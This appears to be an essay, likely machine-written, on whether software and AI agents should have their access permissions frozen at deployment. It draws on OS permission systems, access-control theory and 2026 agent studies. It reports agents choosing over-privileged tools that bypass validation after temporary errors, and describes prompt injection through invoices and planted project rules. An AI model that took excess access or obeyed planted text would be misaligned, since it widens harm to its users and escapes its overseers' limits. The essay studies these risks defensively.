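Permissions can also belong to an exact version of a program, so that changing them requires a new version. Apple's entitlements work roughly like this. Apple's *Entitlements* defines an entitlement as a right that gives a program a capability, such as access to the user's home automation network. The developer declares the entitlements in Xcode, Apple's programming tool, and Xcode embeds the final list in the app's code signature, which is cryptographic data that identifies the signer and reveals later tampering. Removing the signature to escape the list also removes every entitlement, and the app may stop working, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *What are app entitlements, and what do they do?* (2025).

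Apple restricts which entitlements developers can include in the list they sign. *Inside Code Signing Technotes* (2022) quotes Apple's rules for the Mac, under which an app can claim some entitlements freely but needs a provisioning profile, a separate authorisation file, for the restricted ones. A reply in *Provisioning profile entitlements*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, describes the profile as an allowlist. It can contain more entitlements than the app claims, so it sets an upper limit on what the developer can sign.

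This arrangement stops anyone from adding to the list of a version already in use. It does not fix everything the app can do, because some entitlements, such as the one for home automation, also require the user's consent. The Eclectic Light Company says that when an app runs a separate command-line tool to use a feature under the Mac's privacy protection, the app needs the entitlement, not the tool. Someone could therefore replace the tool, and tying the list to the app's version would not stop the new tool from using the app's access.

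The developer can still widen access by signing an update with a longer list, just as an Android developer can widen an app's access by adding permissions to its manifest. Tying access to a version means that any new access requires an update, which helps only if somebody examines the update.

### A named approver

Under the fifth arrangement, a program's access can change only if a particular person approves it, and that person can approve any change.

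AWS's guide has an example that comes close. María administers a company's AWS account and wants Zhang to create user accounts for her. She writes one boundary, which limits the permissions a user can have, for all new users and another for Zhang. He can create users and choose their permissions, but only if he attaches the first boundary to each of them. He forgets at first, and AWS refuses to create the user until he attaches it. María also forbids him to edit either boundary or to remove one from any user, himself included. Zhang can therefore make everyday changes within the limits, and only María can raise them.

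In practice, AWS can check only that a request comes from María's account. Zhang's job includes resetting colleagues' passwords, so María has to block him from resetting hers. Otherwise he could log in as her and approve his own changes. Zhang has no access to the company's storage, but he can create a user who does, so, as AWS notes, María is in effect trusting him with the storage too.

### Whether it is still the same program

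All five arrangements apply to "the program", so they need a way to decide whether a changed program is still the one people approved.

Whether a patched program counts as the same program depends on the test used. Apple's *Applying Code Requirements* defines the designated requirement as the criteria for deciding whether signed code is the same code the system has seen before. For Apple's Mail app, according to Apple's *Understanding the Code Signature*, the requirement is roughly that Apple signed the code and that it has Mail's identifier, so every later version of Mail passes. A much stricter test uses a cryptographic hash, a short value computed from the whole file that changes if a single character does, so even correcting a spelling mistake produces a different program.

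The right test depends on what the original approval was based on. If an engineer read all two hundred lines of version A, the approval covers those lines and a hash is appropriate. If the office trusts a supplier, the supplier's signature is enough, although the office is then also trusting any later update the supplier signs, even a malicious one. Neither test suits version A well, because the employee who deployed it may not have read the code and no supplier vouches for it. The approval was probably based on how the program handled the sample invoices, so the office should at least run those samples again after a patch.

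Patching version A creates a new version, and putting that version into service is a new deployment. But if the office gives it the same two permissions as before, its access has not grown, so the freeze is intact. The patch calls into question only the earlier judgement that the program was safe with those permissions.

It may also be unclear what "the code" includes. Version A probably relies on libraries written by other people, and an update to one of them can change what the program does while the two hundred lines stay the same. An Apple signature covers more than the main program, including even an empty text file inside an app's package, according to Apple's *TN3126 Inside Code Signing*. A test of whether a program is still the same ought to cover everything that determines its behaviour, wherever that is stored.

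By that standard, replacing the model behind version B is a new deployment, even if the tools, the standing instruction and the permissions all stay the same, because the model chooses the program's actions, as the two hundred lines do in version A. The new model might use a password it finds in an e-mail, where the old one would have ignored it. If the model runs on another company's computers, the office can't compute a hash to check whether it has changed and has to rely on the name the provider gives it. If the provider changes the model but keeps the name, version B changes without anyone at the office having decided to change it.

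A change to the standing instruction should also count as a new deployment, since one added sentence was enough to make version B send payment reminders. Counting every new invoice that way would be absurd, even though each one affects what the agent does. A workable rule is to count changes to what the office sets in advance (the model, the instruction and the list of tools) but not what the agent reads on the job. This rule is harder to apply to agents with memory, because a note the agent saved last month can steer it this month much as an instruction would.

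A restart puts the same version back into service with the same permissions, so it is not a new deployment, and a freeze should survive it. On OpenBSD, the limits by default last only as long as the running process. Each night, version A starts with everything its account on the server allows, and keeps that access until it calls unveil and pledge again. OpenBSD's manual says only that a newly started program "hopefully makes a new pledge soon". The office could solve this for pledge with a small launcher, because pledge also lets one program set the promises for the next program it starts. Whoever can edit the launcher could then widen version A's access. Landlock rules and the no_new_privs flag carry over to newly started programs without a launcher.

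Upgrading the operating system can also change a program's access. An older edition of OpenBSD's *pledge* manual lists a promise called tmppath, which allowed programs to use the directory for temporary files. OpenBSD has since withdrawn it, and an unchanged program that requests tmppath now gets an error. Landlock's designers tried to prevent this kind of breakage by requiring each set of rules to name the kinds of action it governs, so that a newer kernel does not restrict an old program further.

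### Who can lift the freeze

A program's access is only ever frozen for particular people and programs, because someone can always lift the freeze. Suppose the owner of the bookkeeping office can open the database settings and give version A any permission within a minute. Version A's access is still frozen for the bookkeeper and for version A itself if neither can change it. It is not technically frozen for the owner, and whether she makes an actual decision matters more than how quickly she can change it. If she widens the access only to clear an error message, she has bypassed the freeze. A compulsory delay might make that less likely, but it does not help if nobody thinks about the request.

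A program's access is not frozen if the program can write to the file that holds its own policy. Many programs read their settings only when they start, so an attacker who takes over version A one night could edit the file and give the program wider access on the next night's run. The program file needs the same protection, because if version A's account can overwrite it, the attacker can delete the calls to pledge before the next run. Unveil can prevent both by hiding these files from the program, provided that the program locks its list before it reads any invoices.

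A program may also be able to change its policy file indirectly. Version B might have no access to the file but be able to send requests to a maintenance script that edits it. It would then have the authority to widen its own access, even though no entry in the access matrix gives it that permission. To establish that a program's access is frozen, an engineer therefore has to trace everyone and everything that can change its policy, as Saltzer and Schroeder did with O'Hara's file.

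The table below shows whether access can still grow under each arrangement, assuming the program cannot directly or indirectly change its own policy or code.

| Arrangement | Growth by an update | Growth by an administrator | Growth by the program itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set | No, the new version gets the old list | No, except by deploying the program again | No |
| Ceiling | Only up to the ceiling | Up to the ceiling, or beyond it if the administrator can edit the ceiling | Only up to the ceiling, and only if it can grant itself permissions |
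| Reduce-only | Yes, the new version can give up less | Yes, at the next start, and at once for permissions held at other services | Not during a run, unless another process hands it an open file |
| Tied to one version | Yes, each version brings its own list | Not without a new version, though users may still give or refuse consent | No |
| Named approver | Only if the approver agrees | Only if the approver agrees or the administrator is the approver | Only if the approver agrees |

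## The argument for fixing access at deployment

The case for freezing a program's access, under any of these arrangements, has six premises:

1. Someone who approves a program judges one program with one set of permissions.
2. People judge later additions to that set less carefully, or not at all.
3. Access beyond what the program needs adds possible harm and no benefit.
4. People can state at deployment what access the program needs.
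5. A freeze holds the program to the access they stated.
6. A new deployment decision costs less than the harm it avoids.

Therefore, the program's access should stay frozen until someone makes a new deployment decision.

Premise 1 is a claim about what an approval is, and premise 3 is partly true by definition. The other premises are empirical. People may take less care over later additions in some offices but not in others. It is also not obvious that anyone can foresee a new program's needs, that a freeze prevents the harm people worry about, or that redeployment is worth the time it takes.

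### One program with one set of permissions

Permissions combine, which is the main reason to think an approval covers only the set of permissions the approver saw. Version A's permission to read the Invoices folder is fairly safe because the program can't send what it reads anywhere except the ledger. Permission to send mail is fairly safe for a program that sees nothing confidential. A program with both can mail clients' invoices to a stranger. An employee who received the two requests a year apart could reasonably approve each and never consider them together. The problem gets worse as permissions accumulate, since a program with nine permissions that gains a tenth also gains nine new pairs.

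But people often approve something broader than a list. An office that hires a bookkeeper approves her for a job and gives her new keys as the job requires. It might approve an agent in the same way. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who tells a browser agent to post a comment on issue 745 at GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. For that task, the agent only needs to open the issue and write in its comment box. The user then asks for a summary of the issue, which calls for different access, so the user never had a fixed list to approve.

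This objection is right that an agent's needs depend on its task, but that dependence makes the permissions more important. An approver can't read an agent's program beforehand, so the permissions are the main thing left to inspect. Christodorescu and colleagues describe two partial exceptions, CaMeL and FIDES, in which the agent writes its plan as code before carrying it out. The office that approves version B "to deal with the invoices" is relying on the permission list to limit the damage if the model misinterprets the task, so its approval doesn't cover a longer list.

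### Less care over later additions

Nobody reviews some later additions to access, such as the permissions Android grants automatically within a group. Others are judged hastily, as when the administrators studied by Xu and colleagues opened security holes while clearing error messages. Neither finding shows whether the same people take more care over a first grant than over a later one.

That comparison could also favor the later decision. On the first day, the office knows version A only from some sample invoices. A year later, it has a log of every night's run and a specific request with a reason. An engineer with that information could judge the addition better than anyone could have judged the original list. The original list may also have received little thought, especially if the developer padded it to avoid asking again.

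But better information helps only if somebody uses it, and the pressures on the two decisions are different. A new program has no access and nobody depends on it yet, so the office can take its time. When more access is requested for a program already in service, refusing may stop tonight's invoices, while the risk from agreeing is vague and distant. That is a reason to expect less care over the later decision, but it doesn't show that less is taken. Premise 2 is false in an organisation that reviews every change of access as thoroughly as a new program. A freeze would add little there, because the organisation already makes the decisions that a freeze is meant to force.

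### Access beyond the need

The "no benefit" half of premise 3 is close to a definition, since access that would help the program do its job isn't beyond its need. The "possible harm" half follows from the fact that a program with extra permissions can still do everything it could do before. Let $R(A)$ be the set of outcomes a program could bring about with the permissions $A$, and let $h(r)$ be the harm from outcome $r$. Then

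$$A \subseteq A' \;\Rightarrow\; \max_{r\in R(A')} h(r)\;\ge\;\max_{r\in R(A)} h(r)$$

An extra permission therefore never improves the worst case, which matters most when an attacker takes over the program. A permission that version A never uses does no harm as long as the program runs its two hundred lines correctly.

However, spare access can improve the average case. If version A could also read the ledger, it could check whether an invoice was already recorded there, and the payment service would be less likely to pay a supplier twice. That permission wasn't on the original list because nobody had thought of duplicates. Spare access may be even more useful to an agent, which can find uses for it without new code.

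A defender of the premise can answer that if catching duplicates is part of the job, then the program needs to read the ledger, and the office should have listed that need. Only access that nobody can name a use for would then count as excess. This answer works, but it depends heavily on the office's ability to list its needs in advance.

### From the premises to a freeze

Even if all six premises are true, they support fixing access at deployment less than they seem to. They compare a freeze only with unexamined growth in access, but an office could also review each addition properly or let permissions expire. Premise 3 is as much a reason to remove stale permissions as to refuse new ones, so it supports a ban on widening access but not a ban on narrowing it. Much also depends on redeployment, because a freeze adds nothing but a form if the employee clicks through it as fast as she would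 have clicked through a permission request.

The best reply is that if a program's access is fixed at deployment, a single approval covers all the access it will ever have. If its permissions can change, whoever approves the program is also accepting the rules for changing them, and ought to know what permissions those rules could eventually allow. Computer scientists have studied how hard that is to find out.

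### Whether a program can ever gain a right

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, added rules for changing the access matrix. A rule's conditions can only require that certain cells contain certain rights. If they do, the rule can add or delete rights, or create or destroy users, programs or resources. They then asked whether any sequence of these changes could put a given right in a cell that had not contained it before.

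Suppose the office has the following matrix and wants to know whether version A can ever read the payroll folder.

| | Payroll folder | Ledger table | Backup program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeper | own, read | own, read | none |
| Version A | none | add rows | none |
| Backup program | read | read | none |

With frozen rights, the answer is in one cell. Version A has no right to the payroll folder and never will.

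The answer becomes yes if we add a rule that Harrison and colleagues use, which lets the owner of a resource give anyone any right to it except ownership. The bookkeeper owns the payroll folder, so she could let version A read it in one step. That answer isn't very informative if the office trusts her not to. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest deleting trusted people from the matrix before asking the question. Li and Tripunitara (2005), in *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, point out that this removes too much, because someone who would never start a change can still be an intermediary in changes that others start. They leave trusted people in the matrix and exclude only the changes those people would start. If the bookkeeper is trusted in that sense, the answer is no again.

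Suppose the system also has a right called "take", which lets one program copy another's permissions. To save time, an administrator gives version A this right over the backup program. Version A can now copy the backup program's permission to read the payroll folder without the folder owner's agreement. To discover this, an analyst would have to check every program that version A can copy from, every program that those programs can copy from, and so on.

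An analyst can still do that for three rows and two simple rules. But Harrison and colleagues proved that if the rules can be anything their model allows, no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. Their proof builds a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, out of access rights. Each square of the tape is a program in the matrix, and each program owns the next one. A program's rights to itself record the symbol on its square and, if the machine is reading that square, the machine's state. Each move of the machine becomes a rule that checks for one combination of rights and replaces it with another. When the machine needs more tape, a rule creates another program. A particular right appears in the matrix if and only if the machine reaches its final state, and mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can predict this for every machine.

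The theorem is about whether a right can appear anywhere new. The office has a narrower question, whether one program can gain a right to one resource. Tripunitara and Li proved in *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* that this question is undecidable too. They also corrected two errors in other parts of the 1976 paper.

Harrison and colleagues caution that the result does not rule out proofs about particular systems. No algorithm can tell for every possible grammar whether it allows a sentence with two readings, yet people have written grammars for particular programming languages and proved them unambiguous. The office might likewise be able to prove that, under its own rules, version A will never read the payroll folder, but it has no method that is sure to work for every set of rules.

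### Rules simple enough to analyse

An algorithm does exist if every rule makes only one change. Harrison and colleagues call such systems "not terribly realistic", since even creating a file and recording its owner takes two changes.

An algorithm also exists if no rule can create anything, because a matrix of fixed size has a finite number of possible contents and a computer could in principle search them all. But the search can be enormous. The office's matrix has three rows for the users and programs, and five columns for the things they can have rights over, which include the users and programs themselves. With four possible rights in each of the fifteen cells, there are $2^{60}$ possible matrices, or about a billion billion. Harrison and colleagues proved that the problem without creation belongs to a class of problems for which the work probably grows exponentially in the worst cases.

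A more useful approach is to allow creation but choose the rules carefully. In *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976) observed that protection rules that look simple "may potentially interact in extremely complex ways", so informal arguments about them tend to miss something. Their work led to the take-grant model, which Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, describes as a response to the 1976 theorem. The model has four rules. A program with the take right over something can copy the rights stored there, and a program with the grant right over something can copy its own rights there. Programs can also create new things and remove their own rights.

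Even these rules can produce surprises. Suppose version A has only the grant right over the backup program. It looks as if version A can give permissions away but not receive any. Yet the two programs can do the following, which adapts an example of Snyder's:

1. Version A creates a container, D, and gets the take and grant rights over it.
2. Version A gives the backup program the grant right over D.
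3. The backup program puts its permission to read the payroll folder into D.
4. Version A takes that permission from D.

An analyst can use a general test instead of looking for such sequences one at a time. If everything in the system is an active user or program, a right can reach version A exactly when an unbroken chain of take and grant rights connects version A to something that already has that right. The direction of each link doesn't matter, which is why the grant right was enough here. Snyder also gives a test for theft, which means gaining a right without anyone who already had it granting it. Version A can steal the payroll permission only if it can obtain the take right over something that has the permission. Nobody starts with the take right over the backup program or the bookkeeper, so theft is impossible here, and version A depends on the backup program's help at step 3. Snyder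 notes that even in a theft, a program might be duped into helping in ways other than granting the right.

Computers can answer the sharing question in linear time, so a system twice the size takes about twice as long to check. Li and Tripunitara give a slower method for a more familiar kind of system, in which owners decide who else can use their resources. Its running time is cubic, so doubling the system's size multiplies the work by about eight. They call it a "myth" that no algorithm can answer such questions when owners control access. In their view, people had confused the rules of ordinary owner-controlled systems with the far more general rules of 1976.

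A short argument can sometimes show that a user will never gain a permission. Tripunitara and Li describe a system in which a user, Alice, owns a file but has no permission to read it. The only rule that adds a read permission requires the person granting it to have one already. Since nobody has one, nobody can ever get one, however many users and files are added or removed.

These results undercut the claim that only a freeze makes future access predictable. If the rules are simple, an office can let permissions change and still work out what access could result. But the office may not like the answer. In a system where owners grant access, the answer to "could version A ever read the payroll folder?" will often be "yes, if the bookkeeper allows it", so the folder's protection depends on how carefully she decides. The formal results therefore support simple rules more than frozen permissions.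 The case for freezing still rests mostly on the claim that people judge later additions badly.

### Tranquility and System Z

A similar dispute arose over the Bell-LaPadula model, which D. Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed in the 1970s. Designers of military computers used it widely. The model gives every program and document a security label, such as "secret" or "unclassified". A program can't read a document with a higher label than its own, and it can't read at one level while writing to a lower one, since that could leak secrets. An access matrix must also permit each access. A system counts as secure if it obeys these rules at the start and at every later moment.

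In *Reasoning About Security Models*, McLean (1987) invented System Z, which meets this definition and protects nothing. Whenever a program asks for any access to any document, System Z lowers every label to the lowest level, enters the permission in the matrix and grants the access. No access breaks the rules, because every program and document then has the same label. McLean had already shown, in *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula*, that a theorem often cited in the model's favour also holds for models that are "obviously not secure".

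The office could make the same mistake with a monthly audit that compares version A's permissions with an approved list. If whoever adds a permission also adds it to the list, version A will pass every audit, no matter how much its access has grown. The audit is useful only if something limits changes to the list.

Bell replied in *Concerning "Modeling" of Computer Security* (1988) that the missing rule was tranquility, which an early version of the model had included. He distinguished two forms of it. Under weak tranquility, labels change only at the explicit request of someone authorized to change them. Under strong tranquility, labels never change after the system starts, which rules out System Z completely.

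McLean had rejected that defence in advance. He wrote that a model with no relabelling would be "too confining to be practical", and Bell and LaPadula's own published rules allowed relabelling. Bell didn't want a total ban either. He described a computer that soldiers carry to a forward observation post. If the enemy is about to capture them, the computer overwrites every file and then relabels everything as unclassified. In the model, that relabelling looks the same as System Z's, because the model doesn't record that the computer wiped the files first.

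The two men disagreed about what a security model is for, but both accepted that labels could sometimes change. McLean tried judging each change as well as its result. Under this approach, a document's label could drop only if no current access would then break the rules and nothing else changed in the same step. He found even this too lax, because a program could wait until nobody was using a document and then lower its label. The comparison therefore supports strict control over who can change the approved level, and on what grounds, more than a permanent freeze. Weak tranquility is close to the arrangement with a named approver.

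### When AI writes the programs

AI authorship increases the number of programs each person has to supervise. Suppose an office deploys one program a month, never retires any, and receives two requests a year to widen each program's access. After three years it has 36 programs, and it handles 12 deployments and about 72 requests a year. If AI lets it deploy ten programs a month instead, after three years it will have 360 programs and handle 120 deployments and about 720 requests a year, or nearly three requests every working day. Because requests grow with the total number of programs, they increasingly outnumber deployments even if the office keeps deploying at the same rate.

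If the same employee handles every request, each one will get less attention, which makes premise 2 more plausible. But a freeze only turns each request into a deployment decision, and an employee with three of those a day may start approving them automatically. First approvals suffer from the same shortage of time. An AI reviewer could take on some of the work, but attackers could exploit its mistakes.

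AI authorship also changes what an approval can be based on. An employee who has no time to read version A's two hundred lines can still read its two permissions, which limit the harm the code can do, whatever it contains. Her approval is then based mostly on the permissions, so it loses most of its value once they expand. This seems a stronger reason to freeze permissions than the number of requests.

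The person who deploys an AI-generated program may not have written its list of permissions either. A model that writes a program can also write the configuration file that requests its access. It might request too much just to get the program working, as hurried administrators do when they grant too much. Fixing access at deployment would preserve that excess, so somebody other than the model has to compare the list with what the program needs before deployment.

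The problem is worse if an agent can grant permissions itself. In the payroll example, the office could disregard the bookkeeper's power to grant access because it trusted her. It has less reason to trust version B, which an outsider can steer with a sentence hidden in an invoice. If version B can grant permission to read the payroll folder, the office should assume that version B, and any program it can give that permission to, may end up reading the folder.

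If an agent can only ask for permissions, a person still decides whether to grant them, but that person may not know enough to decide well. In the GitLab example, the agent has read a web page that anyone could have written on before the user gives it the second task. Christodorescu and colleagues say that the secure option is to clear everything the agent has read and work out its permissions again from the user's words, but the agent then loses what it has learned. If it keeps that material, its next request for access may come from the page rather than the user's task. A bookkeeper who sees a message that version B needs to send mail to finish the invoices can't tell from the message whether the request came from her instructions or from something the program read. Under a freeze, the request fails even if it came from her instructions.

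## Whether the access a program needs can be known at deployment

A freeze that blocks genuine requests is tolerable if such requests are rare. Whether they are rare depends on the argument's fourth premise, that people can state at deployment what access a program needs. The office has a good chance of doing this for version A, because the program's two hundred lines already contain every operation it will ever attempt. It is much harder to do for an agent that takes new instructions.

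### Reading the code and watching it run

An engineer can list the permissions version A needs by finding every line that contacts the mail service or the database and looking up what each call requires. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that analysts can do this for phone apps, because an app usually has a fixed set of tasks and its code shows what each permission is for. The method covers lines that run once a year as well as those that run every night.

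Analyzing a program's code tends to produce too long a list of the access it needs. If version A takes the folder's name from a settings file, the code alone doesn't show that the name is always Invoices, so a cautious analyst has to assume it could be any folder. A mail library that version A uses may be able to delete messages, and it takes extra work to establish that version A never uses that function.

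The engineer could instead run the program on sample invoices, record which permissions it uses and remove the rest. This tends to miss permissions the program needs. Suppose version A also has to create a new ledger table every January. An engineer who watches it only from February to November won't see it create a table and will remove that permission, so the program will be unable to create the next January's table.

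Let $U(x)$ be the permissions the program uses in circumstances $x$, which include the date and the contents of the mailbox. If $T$ is the set of circumstances somebody has tested, $X$ is the set of all those that could occur, and $S$ is the list from a complete analysis of the code, then

$$\bigcup_{x\in T}U(x)\;\subseteq\;\bigcup_{x\in X}U(x)\;\subseteq\;S$$

The middle set is everything the program could ever use. If testing and analysis give the same list, the office has found that set. If they disagree about a permission, somebody has to look at it and decide whether it belongs in the set.

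But a program may use more access than its job requires. If the AI model wrote version A to download the whole mailbox and then pick out the invoices, testing and analysis would both indicate that it needs the whole mailbox. A better test is to remove a permission and check whether the program can still do its job.

*Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for coding agents, which read files of project rules before they start work. An attacker can plant a rule that makes the agent request access it doesn't need. Aletheia uses a model to translate the rules into a list of permissions, then removes one permission and runs the task in a restricted environment. If the results pass the project's tests both with and without the permission, Aletheia reports that the permission was unnecessary for that task. This finding doesn't extend to other tasks, so the January problem remains.

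Removing permissions one at a time can also mislead. If version A can get an invoice from either the mail folder or a backup copy, it will pass the test when either permission is removed alone, but an engineer who then removes both will break it.

### Languages that track access

A compiler can check some of a program's access before the program runs. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses capture checking, an experimental feature of the programming language Scala. In this system, code can reach a file or a network connection only through a capability, a value that carries the right to use that resource. Every function has a type, which describes its inputs and outputs and here also lists the capabilities the function may use, such as access to a particular file. The compiler rejects code that uses a capability its type doesn't declare, so a function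 with an empty list can calculate a result but can't write a file or send anything over the network.

If version A were written this way, the type of its main function would name the Invoices folder and the ledger table. The employee who deploys it could read that one declaration instead of two hundred lines. The declaration would also show the access needed for the January job, even if the code for that job had never run. The check is fairly fast. In *What's in the Box* (2025), it took less than 15 percent of the time the compiler spent on Scala's standard library.

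The declared list can still be too long, because it includes every capability a function might use. It is also only as precise as those capabilities. If the mail library offers a single capability for the whole mailbox, the type can't specify just the Invoices folder. The office also has to trust the compiler, the system that runs the code, and the library that connects the program to the outside world. When the compiler can't verify part of a library, a programmer can mark that part as safe, and the compiler accepts it unchecked.

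In the system Odersky and colleagues built for agents, the model writes short Scala programs instead of calling tools directly, and a program runs only if it compiles. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to compare confidential contracts and summarise the changes. The agent gets a contract database, one output file, a tool for comparing texts, and a second model with no tools. The contracts arrive in a container that accepts only functions with no capabilities, so the agent's code can work on the text but can't send it anywhere. In their experiments, agents wrote code under such rules with no significant loss in performance.

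Somebody still had to decide that this request needed that database and that output file, because the compiler can restrict an agent to a list of needs but can't check whether the list suits the task.

### More than one smallest list

Least privilege may not determine which permission to grant, even when the engineer knows exactly what a program does. Suppose the mail service offers only two permissions for reading mail, one that covers every folder and one that covers a single folder but also allows deleting messages there. Neither includes the other, and Version A could do its job with either. A bug could expose payslips under the first permission or delete invoices under the second.

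Such ties are common in some services. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines Google's and Microsoft's published tables of which permissions allow which operations. More than one set of permissions tied for the smallest sufficient set in 3.2 percent of the Google tasks and about 30 to 33 percent of those on Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft's online services. The tied sets always allowed different operations.

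Ranking permissions by sensitivity often doesn't show which set to choose, because the competing sets get the same rank. Microsoft's scale gives the same level to a grant that reaches 355 endpoints (the addresses at which a service accepts requests) and one that reaches 11. The office has to decide whether it would rather risk its payslips or its invoices, because that preference can't be determined by analyzing the program.

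### Tasks that arrive after deployment

An agent's software doesn't show what access it needs, because users give the same software different tasks. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub. With one common type of credential, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every project its user can reach. To summarise the open issues in one project, it needs two read-only tools. The next task might be to fix a failing build, which requires permission to change code, and the one after that might involve a different project.

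According to Noyan, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, companies typically configure an agent with a fixed set of credentials for every tool its role might need. The agent rarely lacks access it needs, but most of the credentials are unnecessary for any given task.

*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) instead recommends deriving permissions from each task, so that an agent fixing a failing test can't also alter the automated process that builds and releases the software. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, argue for deciding whether to allow each action when the agent attempts it. Both proposals are based on the view that nobody can write a short, sufficient list of permissions for a general-purpose agent at deployment.

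Even when the task is known, its wording may not settle what access it requires. The instruction "pay the attached bill" leaves the recipient and the amount to a document that an outsider may have written. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes PAuth, a system that works out from the user's words which operations to allow and asks the user about anything else. To test it, the researchers took tasks from an existing set covering banking, travel and office work, and wrote more precise versions of the underspecified ones. The test uses 100 tasks in all, along with 634 adversarial calls that PAuth should stop. PAuth should allow the calls for a precise task and ask about those for its vaguer original. But a user who describes a task that precisely has already specified many of the permissions it needs.

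### Asking a model for the list

If an office wants permissions for every new task, it will probably ask a model to write them. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, a paper from May 2026, tests how well models do this on 120 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands in a terminal. The model sees the instruction and the computer's files, and must write a policy that sets which files the agent may read, change or run. People reviewed the correct permissions for each task. Automatic checks then tested whether an agent could finish the task under the model's policy, and whether an attack would succeed.

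Leading models often left out permissions that some step of the task required. They also granted access that the task never used, some of it to sensitive files. The same policy could be too narrow in one place and too wide in another, so telling the model to be stricter or more generous would not fix it. More reasoning didn't help either, because it made some models grant too much access more consistently and others too little.

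Policies improved when the model worked in two stages. It first simulated the task step by step to list everything it might need, then checked whether each entry was necessary. Success on sensitive tasks rose by up to 15.8 percent for models that had been too strict, and attacks succeeded less often with every model tested.

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) tested models on an easier version of the problem. The researchers generated requests for ten real services, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox. For each request, they gave the model the agent's plan, which listed every call the agent would make, and a table of which permissions allowed which calls. The model only had to choose the smallest set of permissions that covered the plan. The researchers compared its choice with that of MiniScope's solver, a conventional program that finds the least sensitive permissions that cover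 the plan. The solver treats a permission as more sensitive if it allows more kinds of call.

GPT 5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the solver in 70 to 83 percent of cases, while two open models did so in only 20 to 34 percent. The first three rarely chose too little access, and did so mostly with Outlook, where the Mail.ReadWrite permission appears to include everything in Mail.Read but does not. Their usual mistake was choosing too much access, though sometimes only slightly. On average, GPT 5's choices allowed 3 to 12 percent more kinds of call than the minimum, depending on the type of request. For Qwen3-30B, one of the open models, the excess reached 119 percent on requests that involved several services.

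The models often left out necessary permissions in the terminal tasks but seldom did so in Zhu and colleagues' test. The two studies can't be firmly compared because they used different tasks and permission systems, but the second group of models probably did better because they could see the plan. If so, much of the difficulty is in foreseeing the steps, and an office that fixes an agent's access at deployment has to foresee them before it knows the tasks.

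MiniScope's solver also depends on the plan, because it finds the smallest permissions for whatever the agent proposes to do. If version B plans to search the whole mailbox for one invoice, the solver will select permission to search the whole mailbox.

A model can also judge each action just before the agent carries it out, without having to predict the rest of the task. Anthropic does this in one mode of its coding agent, Claude Code. According to *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), the model judging the actions missed 17 percent (about nine) of a chosen set of 52 actions in which the agent had overstepped.

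### What an agent uses and what it needs

The office could also give version B generous access for a month, watch what it uses and remove the rest. For this to work, the agent must use powerful tools only when it has to. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents behave this way, using eleven models and 544 simulated scenarios.

Each scenario offers six tools that can complete the task, three with limited access and three with more access than the task requires. In one scenario, the agent has to record that an employee has a new manager. It can use the normal personnel system, which validates the change and notifies people, or it can write directly to the employee database and bypass both steps. The limited tools fail at first with temporary errors, such as a lost connection, to test how the agent responds. A choice counts as over-privileged if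 the agent uses a tool with excess access while it still has a limited one left to try.

Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30 percent of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had the highest rate, at 64.9 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10 percent.

GPT-5.2 chose powerful tools more often after limited ones failed. It started with a powerful tool in only 5 scenarios, but switched to one in 13 scenarios after trying one limited tool and in 35 after trying two. Some of the later switches seem excusable, since an employee who had seen two systems fail might also try something else. But both failures were temporary, and a second attempt would have worked.

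An office that watched such an agent for a month might conclude that the agent needed direct access to the employee database, because it had used this access and its tasks had succeeded. The office couldn't tell from the log that the ordinary personnel system would have worked a moment later. An agent's log can therefore overstate its needs as well as miss rare ones.

Agents may choose over-privileged tools partly because they aren't told how powerful each tool is. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same scenarios on eight models and labeled each tool with its type of access and a cost from 1 to 10. In the model that improved most, the labels reduced over-privileged choices by 19.3 percentage points, half its original rate. Labels in the same format that gave only the tool's response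 time did not have this effect, so the extra text alone can't explain the reduction.

On most models, however, the labels mainly delayed the switch to a powerful tool until the agent had tried all three limited tools once. Combining the labels with an instruction to use the least privilege worked better: seven of the eight models completed more scenarios without any powerful tool, with the largest improvement from 18.8 to 51.1 percent. A few words of text produced a substantial gain, but it would still be unwise to treat such an agent's choices as a measure of the access it needs.

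### Grants that start out too wide

Programs often have excess access from their first day, even when somebody could have worked out what they needed. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite a 2022 study by Koishybayev and colleagues, which found that 99.8 percent of 447,000 GitHub workflows had more access than they needed. A workflow is a set of steps that GitHub runs automatically, for example to test each proposed change to a program. Like version A, most workflows have steps that are written in advance, so an engineer could usually have listed the access they needed. A share so close to 100 percent suggests that people accepted a default setting and that few tried to make such a list.

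The connectors through which ChatGPT and Claude reach other services show the same problem. Zhu and colleagues compared the permissions each connector requested with the smallest set that would support the actions it offered. They found six connectors that asked for too much:

| Connector | Kinds of call its permissions allowed | Kinds of call under the smallest set |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gmail | 50 | 32 |
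| ChatGPT, Google Calendar | 12 | 5 |
| ChatGPT, Notion | 32 | 13 |
| ChatGPT, Dropbox | 44 | 25 |
| Claude, Google file storage | 45 | 27 |
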